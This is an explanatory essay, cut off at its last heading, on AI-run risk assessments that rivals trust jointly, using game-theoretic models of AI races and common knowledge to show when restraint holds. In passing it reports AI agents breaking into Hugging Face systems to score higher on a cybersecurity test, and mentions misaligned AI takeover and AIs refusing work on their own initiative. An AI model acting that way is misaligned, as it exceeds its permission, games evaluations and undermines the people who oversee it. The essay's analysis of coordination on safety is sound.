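# Jointly trusted AI risk assessments and mutual restraint between rivals

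## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Governments and companies can keep racing to build advanced AI even when they all fear it could cause a catastrophe. Suppose two rivals, such as the United States and China, or a leading laboratory and its closest competitor, both think the next generation of systems might escape human control. Both would rather slow down together than race. But neither knows whether the other takes the danger as seriously, or can be sure that the other would hold back even if it did, so both keep racing. Jointly trusted risk assessments are one proposed solution. AI systems would do much of the work of estimating how likely and how bad certain outcomes are, and each rival would accept the results as a basis for its own decisions. Each could then choose to slow down without simply giving the other the lead.

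That choice is called mutual restraint, in which rivals each slow or limit AI development on the understanding that the others do the same. First-mover advantage, the gain to a country or company from reaching a decisive AI capability before its rival, makes such restraint harder. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, put the commercial part of that gain at trillions of dollars a year in an essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He called it a trap, a prize so glittering that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain AI at all. Governments also have a military advantage to gain.

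Some people inside AI companies now share outsiders' fear of the technology. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to pace their work so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, went further and called for a coordinated slowdown as a matter of survival. Competitors can tell from such remarks that some people at OpenAI are worried, but not what the company will do next quarter.

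Philosophers and game theorists distinguish mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, though they may not know that the others know it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* illustrates the difference with a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown. The guest glares, and the waiter says that he is sorry and that it was his fault. He already knew that he had spilled the gravy and could see from her face that she knew, but she could not tell whether he accepted the blame. His apology makes his fault common knowledge, so both can take it for granted in whatever follows. Two governments that have privately reached the same alarming estimate are like the waiter and the guest before the apology, because both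 know the estimate but it is not yet common knowledge between them.

### Where the idea comes from

Lukas Finnveden set out the core argument in Forethought's *Project ideas* (January 2024), crediting many of the ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI. He reasoned that very few people want a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) to seize power by force. If one does, the most likely reason is that people underestimated the risk. He argued that excellent analysis would prevent many such mistakes if decision-makers trusted it. In a later Forethought piece, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he called most of the takeover risk a matter of "unforced errors" and estimated that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger.

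That figure is one researcher's judgement, and it estimates the value of good beliefs, which a good assessment cannot guarantee. It also applies to only part of the racing problem. Better analysis can correct a developer's underestimate of the danger. But some developers may see the danger clearly and race anyway because they expect their rivals to, and they lack assurance that those rivals will hold back.

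In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber considers how AI advisers could help humanity respond to the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design still more capable AI systems and progress escapes human control. He names three conditions: people consult AI advisers and trust them; the advisers deserve that trust, because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true and avoid fooling themselves; and the advisers share enough of those methods that different advisers, and different people, can rely on one another's reasoning. If all three hold, he argues, the advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion if and only if it is a real danger, and humanity could coordinate around the warning. Goldhaber lists shared methods separately because real advisers will not be perfectly rational. If they were, and they started from the same assumptions,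 they could not go on disagreeing once their conclusions were common knowledge, according to Aumann's agreement theorem, a result in game theory.

Goldhaber sketches two ways this might happen. In one, nearly everybody has a truthful adviser, each person realises that others are hearing much the same thing, and opinion shifts so broadly that racing stops. In the other, every government listens to AI advisers. Leaders then understand their position and the consequences of their options, and they know that their rivals are weighing the same strategic advice. The advisers also recommend hardware and institutions that states could use to check on each other. Goldhaber writes that this "turns an adversarial game into a cooperation game". This is the essay's boldest claim, and he does not derive it; whether shared advice can have that effect depends on what each side stands to gain by racing. He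 also acknowledges other weak points, including flattery and bias in the advisers, the difficulty of validating their advice, and the chance that AI capabilities advance faster than the effort to build wise advisers.

Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) suggests making AIs better at strategy. Dai had earlier hoped for AIs good enough at philosophy to guide people through the transition to advanced AI, but came to think this may be too hard. Strategic competence seems more achievable to him, although it too gets little feedback from reality. An AI with enough of it might conclude that recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, is too dangerous while its own grasp of alignment, philosophy or strategy is poor. It might then persuade humans to pause, or help them do it. He prefers this to AIs that refuse such work on their own initiative,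 since a developer could train the refusal away. He warns, however, that better strategy would also help misaligned AIs take over.

A reader of the post replied that many people already have the strategic competence to see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they lack the ability to coordinate the world. This seems right, and it counts against any version of the proposal that relies on good advice alone. Goldhaber replied that strategic skill will mostly come with general capability, whereas shared and trusted standards of reasoning need validation, auditing and institutions that nobody will build by default.

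### Treaties, declarations and verification

Unlike a treaty, a jointly trusted assessment contains no promises. Two rivals can accept every number in it and remain free to do as they like, which makes it easier to agree on than a treaty but weaker once agreed. Forethought offers the Congressional Budget Office, the non-partisan body that has supplied the US Congress with estimates since the 1970s, as a model for a government agency that would use AI to advise on policy. Democrats and Republicans can likewise work from the same estimate of what a bill will cost and then vote on opposite sides.

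A joint declaration is a public statement of what its signatories think or want. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI laboratories signed one on the need to be able to pace AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Unlike a private memo, the declaration let every competitor see who had signed. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting speed-up is hard to predict. An assessment would have to go further, by putting a probability or a range on the outcome and explaining the reasoning to people who did not sign and do not share the signatories' instincts.

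Verification is how one side checks that the other is doing what it promised, such as no longer building a particular kind of system. A risk assessment addresses how dangerous that kind of system is, so a government could be fully persuaded of the danger and still have no idea what is running in its rival's data centres.

### Why AI systems would do the work

Expert panels already write risk assessments, but one reason to bring in AI is speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a panel took two years to report, developers would have long since replaced the systems it described.

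Evidence is also expensive to gather. Society tends to agree on an answer only where the evidence is overwhelming, and Finnveden hopes that cheap, competent AI labour could gather that much evidence on much harder topics. In a July 2024 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Shulman was more interested in questions where the evidence stays mixed. If the fairest estimate is that a claim is 70% likely to be true, people whom the claim suits will treat it as certain and their opponents will treat it as false. An unbiased estimate is most valuable in such cases, and the danger from advanced AI looks like one of them.

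The most distinctive advantage is that investigators can test an AI's methods on questions with known answers. A model whose training data stop at the end of 2021 can forecast the events of 2022, and anyone with a record of that year can score the forecasts. Human experts can't be tested this way because they can't forget what they already know. If a system keeps answering unseen questions correctly, that is evidence that it is competent and, Finnveden argues, that it is honest, since bias would make its answers less accurate. Investigators could also use such tests to compare ways of reasoning, then apply the best ones to questions that nobody can yet score.

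It is uncertain whether this carries over. Shulman points out that there has been only one history, so there are few independent cases of large events to learn from, and none of an AI catastrophe. Finnveden adds that confidence in an AI's honesty will sometimes require considerable progress on alignment.

Rivals might not need to share a system. Shulman imagines people of every party, country and religion training models for predictive accuracy, examining them with the same techniques and finding that their answers match, much as geologists of all faiths accept plate tectonics. The matching answer would then be a Schelling point, a solution people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. This is a conjecture about future systems, but if it is right, a government would not have to trust its rival's system without evidence.

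### A finding that can come out either way

The assessment may find that the risk is low, or that it is high for one kind of system and negligible for another. Rivals would then have reason to drop a burdensome restraint, and advocates of a pause would have to take that finding into account. Goldhaber insists that the outcome be left open. He warns that if the builders of an adviser decide its answer in advance, "the trust and ability to coordinate is gone".

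A simple probability calculation supports his claim. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance of severe danger, and believes the assessors would report severe danger nine times in ten if it existed and one time in ten if it did not. After reading such a report, the government should raise its estimate to about 69%. If it instead believes the assessors would have reported severe danger whatever the evidence, its estimate should stay at 20%. Because the result depends on what the government believes about the assessors, even an honest assessment is useless for coordination if it looks rigged.

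Awkwardly for the proposal, some of its supporters already favour restraint. Goldhaber says he opposes uncontrolled intelligence explosions, and Wei Dai calls an AI-assisted pause a "victory condition". A sceptical company, or a ministry in Beijing, will notice this. Finnveden suggests settling the AI-based methods early and agreeing to give them weight while nobody knows which side they will favour. Once the answers are out, anyone who dislikes them has a motive to deny that the methods work. The chance to agree early probably shrinks as people put the question to ever more capable public models.

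### Five links

An assessment can lead to a slowdown only if five steps succeed in sequence. Even if each step had an 80% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Partial success can still be useful, since a government that trusts the finding may tighten its own safety rules whatever its rival does.

1. AI systems produce the assessment. Finnveden is unsure whether AI will be able to analyse these dangers before it is able to cause them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* is more hopeful: as AI automates research and development, anyone willing to spend enough computing power will be able to build strong tools for such work quickly, and building them will eventually stop being the hard part.

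2. The rivals trust it. Shulman thinks the hardest case comes early, when one side leads. The laggard has little ability to check the leader's model, and the leader is reluctant to hand the model over because it is the source of its bargaining power.

3. Their acceptance becomes common knowledge. Two governments could run the same analysis, believe it, and keep quiet. Goldhaber's scenarios assume that everyone knows the others are consulting similar advisers, and secretive states may not oblige.

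4. The finding changes what each side should do. If racing pays better whatever the rival does, two governments can agree entirely about the danger and still race.

5. The sides act. Shulman did not sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. A voluntary pause, he argued, shifts influence to whichever developers worry least, and it may use up a willingness to stop that would buy far more safety later, when AI is close to automating its own development. He said that he might think differently about a binding international agreement with all the great powers behind it.

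## When a shared view of the risk changes what rivals should do

If a government accepts a finding of severe danger, whether it has reason to slow down depends on how much it would gain by getting ahead, how much of the danger it could avoid by holding back, and how likely its rival is to hold back too. Game theorists have built several small models of this choice. Their conclusions about what an alarming assessment would achieve differ, mainly because the models are based on different assumptions about whether restraint by one side, or by both, would make anyone safer.

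### The line between two games

The simplest model is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. In the model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to managing risk.

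Exactly one country develops the technology first and receives a payoff A. The other adopts it later and receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country is still first with probability x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of misuse, loss of control or war that acceleration brings.

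Suppose first that the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates instead, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, but it also triggers the shared cost, so it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference between the two is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first part of this expression is the gain from pulling ahead, which we can call g:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

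Now suppose the rival accelerates. Holding back gives xA + (1 − x)B − c, and accelerating gives 0.5A + 0.5B − c. Both include c because the rival has already triggered the cost, so accelerating is better by g.

If c is smaller than g, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both held back. If c is larger than g, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its own choice alone.

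For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. Then g = 0.2 × 80 = 16. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is Country 1's expected payoff and the second is Country 2's.

| c = 10 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1 races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

| c = 25 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
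| **Country 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| **Country 1 races** | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

When c is 10, a country facing a cautious rival gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back, so both sides would be tempted to break an agreement to hold back. When c is 25, racing against a cautious rival brings only 51, which is less than the 60 from holding back, so neither side would be tempted. A trusted assessment that raised both governments' estimate of c from 10 to 25 would therefore remove the incentive to cheat, while one that lowered it from 25 to 10 would undo restraint that had been stable.

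The parameter c measures only the extra danger from accelerating, not the total danger from AGI. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 250. Then c = 10 means that acceleration adds 4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and c = 25 means that it adds 10. The line between the two games lies at 6.4 percentage points. Neither government could tell which game it was in from a report that AGI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, because the chance might be just as high at a slower pace. The assessors would have to estimate how much safer a slower pace would be. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if speed and risk turn out to be unrelated.

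An assessment could also change g. If it convinced both governments that the country in second place would receive 60 instead of 20, g would fall to 8, and a cost of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. Findings about how quickly a follower could catch up, or how far the benefits would spread, might therefore matter as much as findings about danger.

### How confident each side must be

In the coordination game, a country should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will. Let q be the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. If the rival does hold back, holding back is better than racing by c − g. If the rival races, holding back is worse by g. On average, then, holding back is better by

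q(c − g) − (1 − q)g = qc − g

This is positive when q is greater than g/c. The belief threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which a country does better to hold back, is therefore q* = g/c. Abraham and colleagues do not state this formula, but it follows from RAND's payoffs. When c is 25, the threshold is 16/25, so a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 64% likely to do the same.

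A more alarming finding lowers the threshold further. The threshold is 32% when c is 50 and 10% when c is 160. When c is 10, the formula gives 160%, so no amount of confidence in the rival would be enough. An assessment can therefore help even after it has moved both countries into the coordination game, because they need less trust in each other when the danger is worse.

But the threshold never reaches zero, so a country that is certain its rival will race should race too, however large c is. In this model, an assessment can move c across the line but cannot by itself remove the racing equilibrium. Neither country can learn q from the assessment either, because each country's choice depends on what it believes about the other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify each other's commitments, as well as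 a shared assessment.

### If somebody will deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. He argues that a catastrophe shared by everyone has no deterrent effect, however large it is. In his model, the first player to deploy AGI becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, D is the loss to each player if it is not, and I is the leader's investment. If the winner takes everything, the two players can expect:

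Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose that AGI is worth 100 and has an 80% chance of being safe, that each player would lose 400 in a catastrophe, and that the investment is 10. The leader can expect to lose 10 and the follower 80, so each player would rather deploy than let the rival do it, even though deploying has a negative expected value. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". Here, deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 112.5, but each player prefers leading to following once it is worth more than 12.5. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the first threshold to 212.5 and leaves the second unchanged. Tan infers that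 even a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable or sharing the winner's prize.

The result depends on assuming that one player will deploy. Tan compares leading with following, but not with both waiting. He contrasts his race with a nuclear standoff, where waiting preserves the peace, so the prospect of destruction does deter an attack. In his race, waiting only exposes a country to its rival's mistakes.

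In RAND's model, c also cancels out when the rival accelerates, so racing is then better by 16 whether c is 10 or 1,000. But RAND's game also includes an outcome in which both countries hold back and neither incurs c, so the size of the danger can matter. Tan explains that the models differ because Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas he takes the rival's acceleration as given. In terms of the belief threshold, he sets q to zero.

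This may be a fair description of the last weeks of a secretive race, but it is less convincing for the years before. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer as research continues, so two rivals who both waited would face a smaller risk later. Mutual restraint would give them that benefit, but Tan compares the players' payoffs at a single moment and leaves the value of waiting to future work.

Another of Tan's arguments is harder to dismiss. Each player may think that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, deploying first brings an extra benefit of 0.1 × D, which Tan calls the saviour premium, because it prevents a more dangerous deployment. In the example the premium is worth 40, which is more than the investment, so the player would rather deploy a worthless AGI than let its rival go first. The premium grows with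 D, so an assessment that convinced both sides of the danger but left each sure that its own AGI would be safer could speed up the race. To prevent this, the assessors would also have to compare the rivals' safety methods, or show that nobody's methods are reliable yet.

### Whether enough danger can end the race

In RAND's model, racing remains an equilibrium however great the danger, because a country that holds back alone is no safer. Two models from 2026 drop this assumption, and in both a sufficiently alarming finding can make racing irrational even when the rival races.

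*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states towards superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. In the model, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth less by an amount that depends on the winner's advantage, and C is the harm from a catastrophe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. Each state's chance of winning depends on whether each one races or pauses, the gap in their capabilities, and the uncertainty over what it takes to build superintelligence.

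The model produces four strategic worlds:

- In Preemption, both states race, because they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- In Trust, each state pauses if the other does and races if the other does, as in RAND's coordination game.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and this is the only stable outcome.

The paper's formulas put the boundaries at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9 if the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). Preemption holds below the lower boundary, Trust between the two, and Safe Harmony above the higher one, so each state would pause regardless of its rival only if it thought a catastrophe almost nine times as bad as victory was good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. An assessment could therefore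 encourage restraint by showing that the route to superintelligence is unclear, even if it contained nothing new about the danger.

Safe Harmony is possible in this model because the winner's choice alone determines the risk. A state that pauses may still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. But a state that had stopped development could hardly win, so the model's "pause" is more like careful development. RAND's assumption that the rival's racing endangers everyone seems more realistic for a full halt. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

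*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed v. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β.

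Fudenberg and Koh compare permanent racing with a strategy they call pacing, in which the firm that is behind races to catch up and the leader chooses when to slow down. Once they are level at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does. The paper summarises the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as damaging as it really is. There are two cut-offs, (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 in one of the paper's examples, where α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5.

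Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The firms count only their own profits, and the public might well prefer them to slow down. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in RAND's coordination game. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

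This last result has no counterpart in RAND's model. It arises because the leader controls how far the most advanced system is above the safety threshold. By slowing to the pace of safety research, the leader can remove the danger until its rival catches up. When the hazard is high enough, the leader gains more from this safe period than it loses by giving up its lead, even if the rival never slows down. Against a rival that always races, a leader facing a hazard of 0.9, just below the cut-off, would earn 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down temporarily. If the assessment found a slightly higher hazard, slowing down could become the better choice.

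So whether an assessment can remove the racing equilibrium depends on whether one side can reduce the danger alone. A clear leader plausibly can for a while, but a laggard that pauses does little to restrain the most advanced system. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know where the safety threshold is. Real firms do not, and finding it would be one of the main tasks of a jointly trusted assessment.

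### Why the leader and the laggard may respond differently

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the risk, and list both assumptions among the limits of their work. If the payoffs differ, each country has its own g, and mutual restraint is stable only if c exceeds both. Suppose that in the earlier example Country 2 values first place at 170, while Country 1 still values it at 100. Country 2's gain from pulling ahead is then 0.2 × 150 = 30. If both countries accept that c is 25, Country 1 would hold back if it expected Country 2 to do so, but Country 2 will race regardless. Country 1 can see this, and it gets 35 by racing but only 19 by holding back, so both race.

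A gap in capabilities can have a similar effect even when both sides value victory equally. In one example from the model by Roussel and colleagues, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause and could raise it to 97% by racing alone. The laggard could raise its chance from 12% to 38% by doing the same. The laggard therefore has much more to gain by breaking a joint pause, although it is still likely to lose.

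If uncertainty is as low as before and the winner takes everything, this frontrunner should pause regardless of what its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard should join it only once C exceeds about 3.6. If both trusted an assessment that put C at 2, the frontrunner should pause and the laggard should race. In practice, a frontrunner might refuse to pause while its rival races, since its chance of winning would fall from 88% to 62%.

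To the state that is behind, a joint pause can look like an agreement to stay in second place. Enough evidence of danger would outweigh this concern in the model, but a promise to share the benefits might do so sooner, because a smaller advantage for the winner gives both states less reason to race. Tan makes a similar recommendation. In his model, the incentive to deploy first disappears if the winner and the follower share the prize equally.

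### Information about danger and information about who is ahead

A risk assessment of an AI system may also reveal who is ahead. To explain why a system is dangerous, assessors usually have to describe what it can do, and if only one company has such a system, its rivals will learn how far behind they are. Knowing this can make a race riskier, even when the information is accurate.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022; an early draft of work later published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*) studies this effect in a model where two players with different capabilities decide how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The winner deploys its AI, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely a disaster is. The paper compares three situations: neither player knows either capability, each knows only its own, and both know both.

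If public information shows players that they are far apart, they have less reason to cut corners, because doing so is unlikely to change the result, but if it shows that they are close, they have more reason. This added temptation is strongest when the slightest advantage guarantees victory, as in a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that Emery and colleagues generalise. In that case, the leader's chance of deploying safely equals the capability gap divided by the players' enmity, up to a maximum of 100%. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a player minds its rival winning. If enmity is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes deployment perfectly safe, a gap of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.1 leaves an 89% chance. These figures come from a very simple model and are not forecasts, but they show how much can depend on the players learning that they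 are close.

Because real races also involve luck, Emery and colleagues vary how decisive a small advantage is. In their main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when this decisiveness is above about 6, on a scale where 0 means that victory is pure chance. Below that, public knowledge makes the race safer on average, because many pairs of rivals learn that their capabilities are not close. They suggest that a small advantage would be more decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if it depended on finding new algorithms. Even a wide gap may not be reassuring. In a model they cite by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a wider gap raises the risk of disaster when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

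These models give assessors a reason to think carefully about what they disclose, but not to hide the danger itself, since the players differ only in what they know about capabilities. Assessors might describe the risks of a class of systems without saying who is closest to building one. That would be difficult if only one company had such a system, and rivals might distrust conclusions whose evidence they could not see.

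Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when firms can see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that breaks a joint slowdown can build a lead before its rival notices, and the longer the delay, the larger the lead. At intermediate levels of danger, the slowdown holds only if the delay is short enough. Joint racing also becomes an equilibrium again at every level of danger, though only under a weaker definition of equilibrium that does not require every threatened response to be credible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

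Emery and colleagues find that visibility can be dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it supports restraint, largely because their models differ in timing. Players in the first model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other, so learning that they are close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Each firm in the second can watch its rival and speed up if the rival cheats, which gives both a reason not to cheat. Tan adds that monitoring could calm a race while the rival is far from deploying AGI but provoke a sprint when it is close. Two close rivals might therefore do better to agree on a limit before they learn exactly where each stands, and then let inspectors report only whether each is keeping to it.

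## What common knowledge adds to private agreement

Suppose two governments privately read the same assessment, and each concludes that c, the extra danger from accelerating, is 25. With the gain from pulling ahead (g) still at 16, each needs to be at least 64% confident that its rival will show restraint. To judge that, it has to work out whether its rival believed the assessment and expects restraint in return.

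The philosopher David Lewis analysed this kind of mutual expectation in *Convention* (1969), and the mathematician Robert Aumann formally defined common knowledge in 1976. Let F be the fact that c is 25, and let E(F) mean that both governments know F. If both also know E(F), then E(E(F)), or E²(F) for short, is true. F is mutual knowledge if E(F) is true, and common knowledge if E(F), E²(F), E³(F) and so on without end are all true.

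Nobody can think through an infinite list, but Lewis argued that a single event can support every item on it if the event shows people both the fact and each other's awareness of it. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) tested whether people make this inference. Its 60 participants read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally, who learn of events such as a car crash. When the two had witnessed an event together, participants rated Edward's certainty that it had happened at 88 out of 100. They still rated his certainty at 73 for a thought with six layers of the form "she understands that I realise that she knows".

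The participants also considered a sentence with eighteen layers, which nobody could follow. About 63% thought Edward would be justified in believing it after a public event, compared with 23% when only one of the two characters knew that the other knew. The samples were small, but the results suggest that people treat public events as a source of common knowledge, and that a minority also see common knowledge where there is none.

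### When the news travels by message

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the electronic mail game, which shows how much can depend on the missing levels. To apply it to the two rivals, suppose c is equally likely to be 10 or 25, and only Country 1's assessors can find out which. If they find that c is 25, their computer sends a message to Country 2. Country 2's computer automatically confirms receipt, Country 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing, so the computers will send about 100 messages on average.

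If Country 2 has received no message, either c is 10, or c is 25 and the first message failed. It is 100 times as likely that c is 10, in which case racing is better whatever the rival does. Country 2 therefore races.

Now suppose Country 1 knows that c is 25 and has sent its message, but has received no confirmation. There was a 1% chance that the message would fail, and a 0.99% chance that it would arrive but the confirmation would fail. Country 1 should therefore put the chance that its message failed at 50.25%, and if it did fail, Country 2 is racing. The chance that Country 2 is holding back is at most 49.75%, which is below the threshold of 64%, so Country 1 races even though it knows that c is 25.

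The same calculation applies to Country 2 if it received the first message but heard nothing after confirming it. Its confirmation probably failed, and if so, Country 1 is racing for the reason just given, so Country 2 should race too. The argument repeats for every later message, because each confirmation removes one country's doubt but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived. Both countries therefore race however many messages arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out the formal version, with two email users in place of the countries.

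If the high value of c is 40 instead of 25, the threshold falls to 40% and the argument fails at its second step. Country 1 is still unsure whether its message arrived, but a 49.75% chance that it did is now enough to justify holding back, if Country 1 expects Country 2 to hold back on receiving the message. Restraint is then an equilibrium after a single message, as long as messages fail less than a third of the time. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium.

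### When each side makes its own estimate

Similar doubts arise when nobody sends any messages. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later developed the idea. In a global game, each player makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. Suppose each government runs its own assessment, which comes within one point of the true c, and has no other information.

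A government whose estimate is below 16 will race, because racing then gives it a better outcome whatever its rival does. If its estimate is just above 16, its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be lower or higher, so there is about a 50% chance that the rival will race. At that level of danger, a government would need to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back before showing restraint, so it races too. This gives a government with a slightly higher estimate the same reason to race, and the reasoning repeats for higher estimates until c reaches 32, where the belief threshold is exactly 50%.

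If c is 25, both governments will therefore race, even though each is certain that c is at least 23 and that its rival's estimate is within two points of its own. A public estimate that both accept would remove each government's doubt about what the other has concluded and make restraint possible.

| True value of c | With slightly different private estimates | With a public estimate that both accept |
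|---|---|---|
| Below 16 | Both race | Both race |
| 16 to 32 | Both race | Restraint and racing are both equilibria |
| Above 32 | Restraint and racing are both equilibria | Restraint and racing are both equilibria |

If each country would lose 250 in a catastrophe, the middle row covers cases where acceleration adds between 6.4 and 12.8 percentage points to its probability. Publication can make the most difference in these cases. Above that range, restraint is possible with private estimates alone, but not guaranteed. In Carlsson and van Damme's standard case, there is also a level of expected loss above which restraint is best whatever the rival does, and reasoning downwards from that level would eliminate racing wherever acceleration adds more than 32 to the expected loss. RAND's model has no such level, so this reasoning cannot be applied to it.

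This is a problem for Goldhaber's hope that common knowledge will follow once everyone has a similarly good AI adviser. In a global game, the governments reach similar conclusions separately, and in the middle range that is not enough. They would need to see the same conclusion and see each other accept it.

The result depends on the governments having little public information to begin with. If they share a public estimate that is accurate enough compared with their private ones, restraint becomes an equilibrium again. The result also assumes that officials follow a long chain of reasoning to its end.

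### Getting close enough

Strict common knowledge is hard to achieve, since there is always some chance that the other side missed an announcement. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed a weaker standard, common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. When p is 100%, this amounts to common knowledge.

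Suppose an international body makes an announcement only if it finds that c is 25, and each government has a 2% chance of missing it. Each government that sees the announcement can be 98% sure that the other saw it too. That is above the 64% threshold, so both can hold back. The announcement therefore does more for restraint than a hundred confirmed messages in the email game, where each message has only a 1% chance of being lost but p never quite reaches 50%, no matter how many arrive.

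*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) makes a similar point with a mediator who informs both players on equal terms. The players can then coordinate if the chance of a message failing is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. In the simple case above, coordination is possible even if each government has up to a 36% chance of missing the announcement. Rivals can therefore rely on an imperfect channel, but it must not leave either side waiting for the other's reply.

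A joint signature provides such a channel, because each side watches the other accept the same text. Simultaneous publication in both capitals would also work, and would include people who were not at the ceremony. Under either method, a government can't be sure what its rival will do. When c is 25, there are still two equilibria even if both sides know everything about the danger and each other's acceptance of it. One is worth 60 to each country and the other is worth 35.

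A public commitment to hold back addresses this remaining uncertainty. If both governments believe each other's promises, each has reason to keep its own. But a government that secretly intends to race has reason to make the same promise, because it would get 51 against a cautious rival and only 35 against a racing one. A promise is therefore weak evidence of intentions unless breaking it would harm the government that made it or be easy to detect.

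### Whether a secret assessment could work

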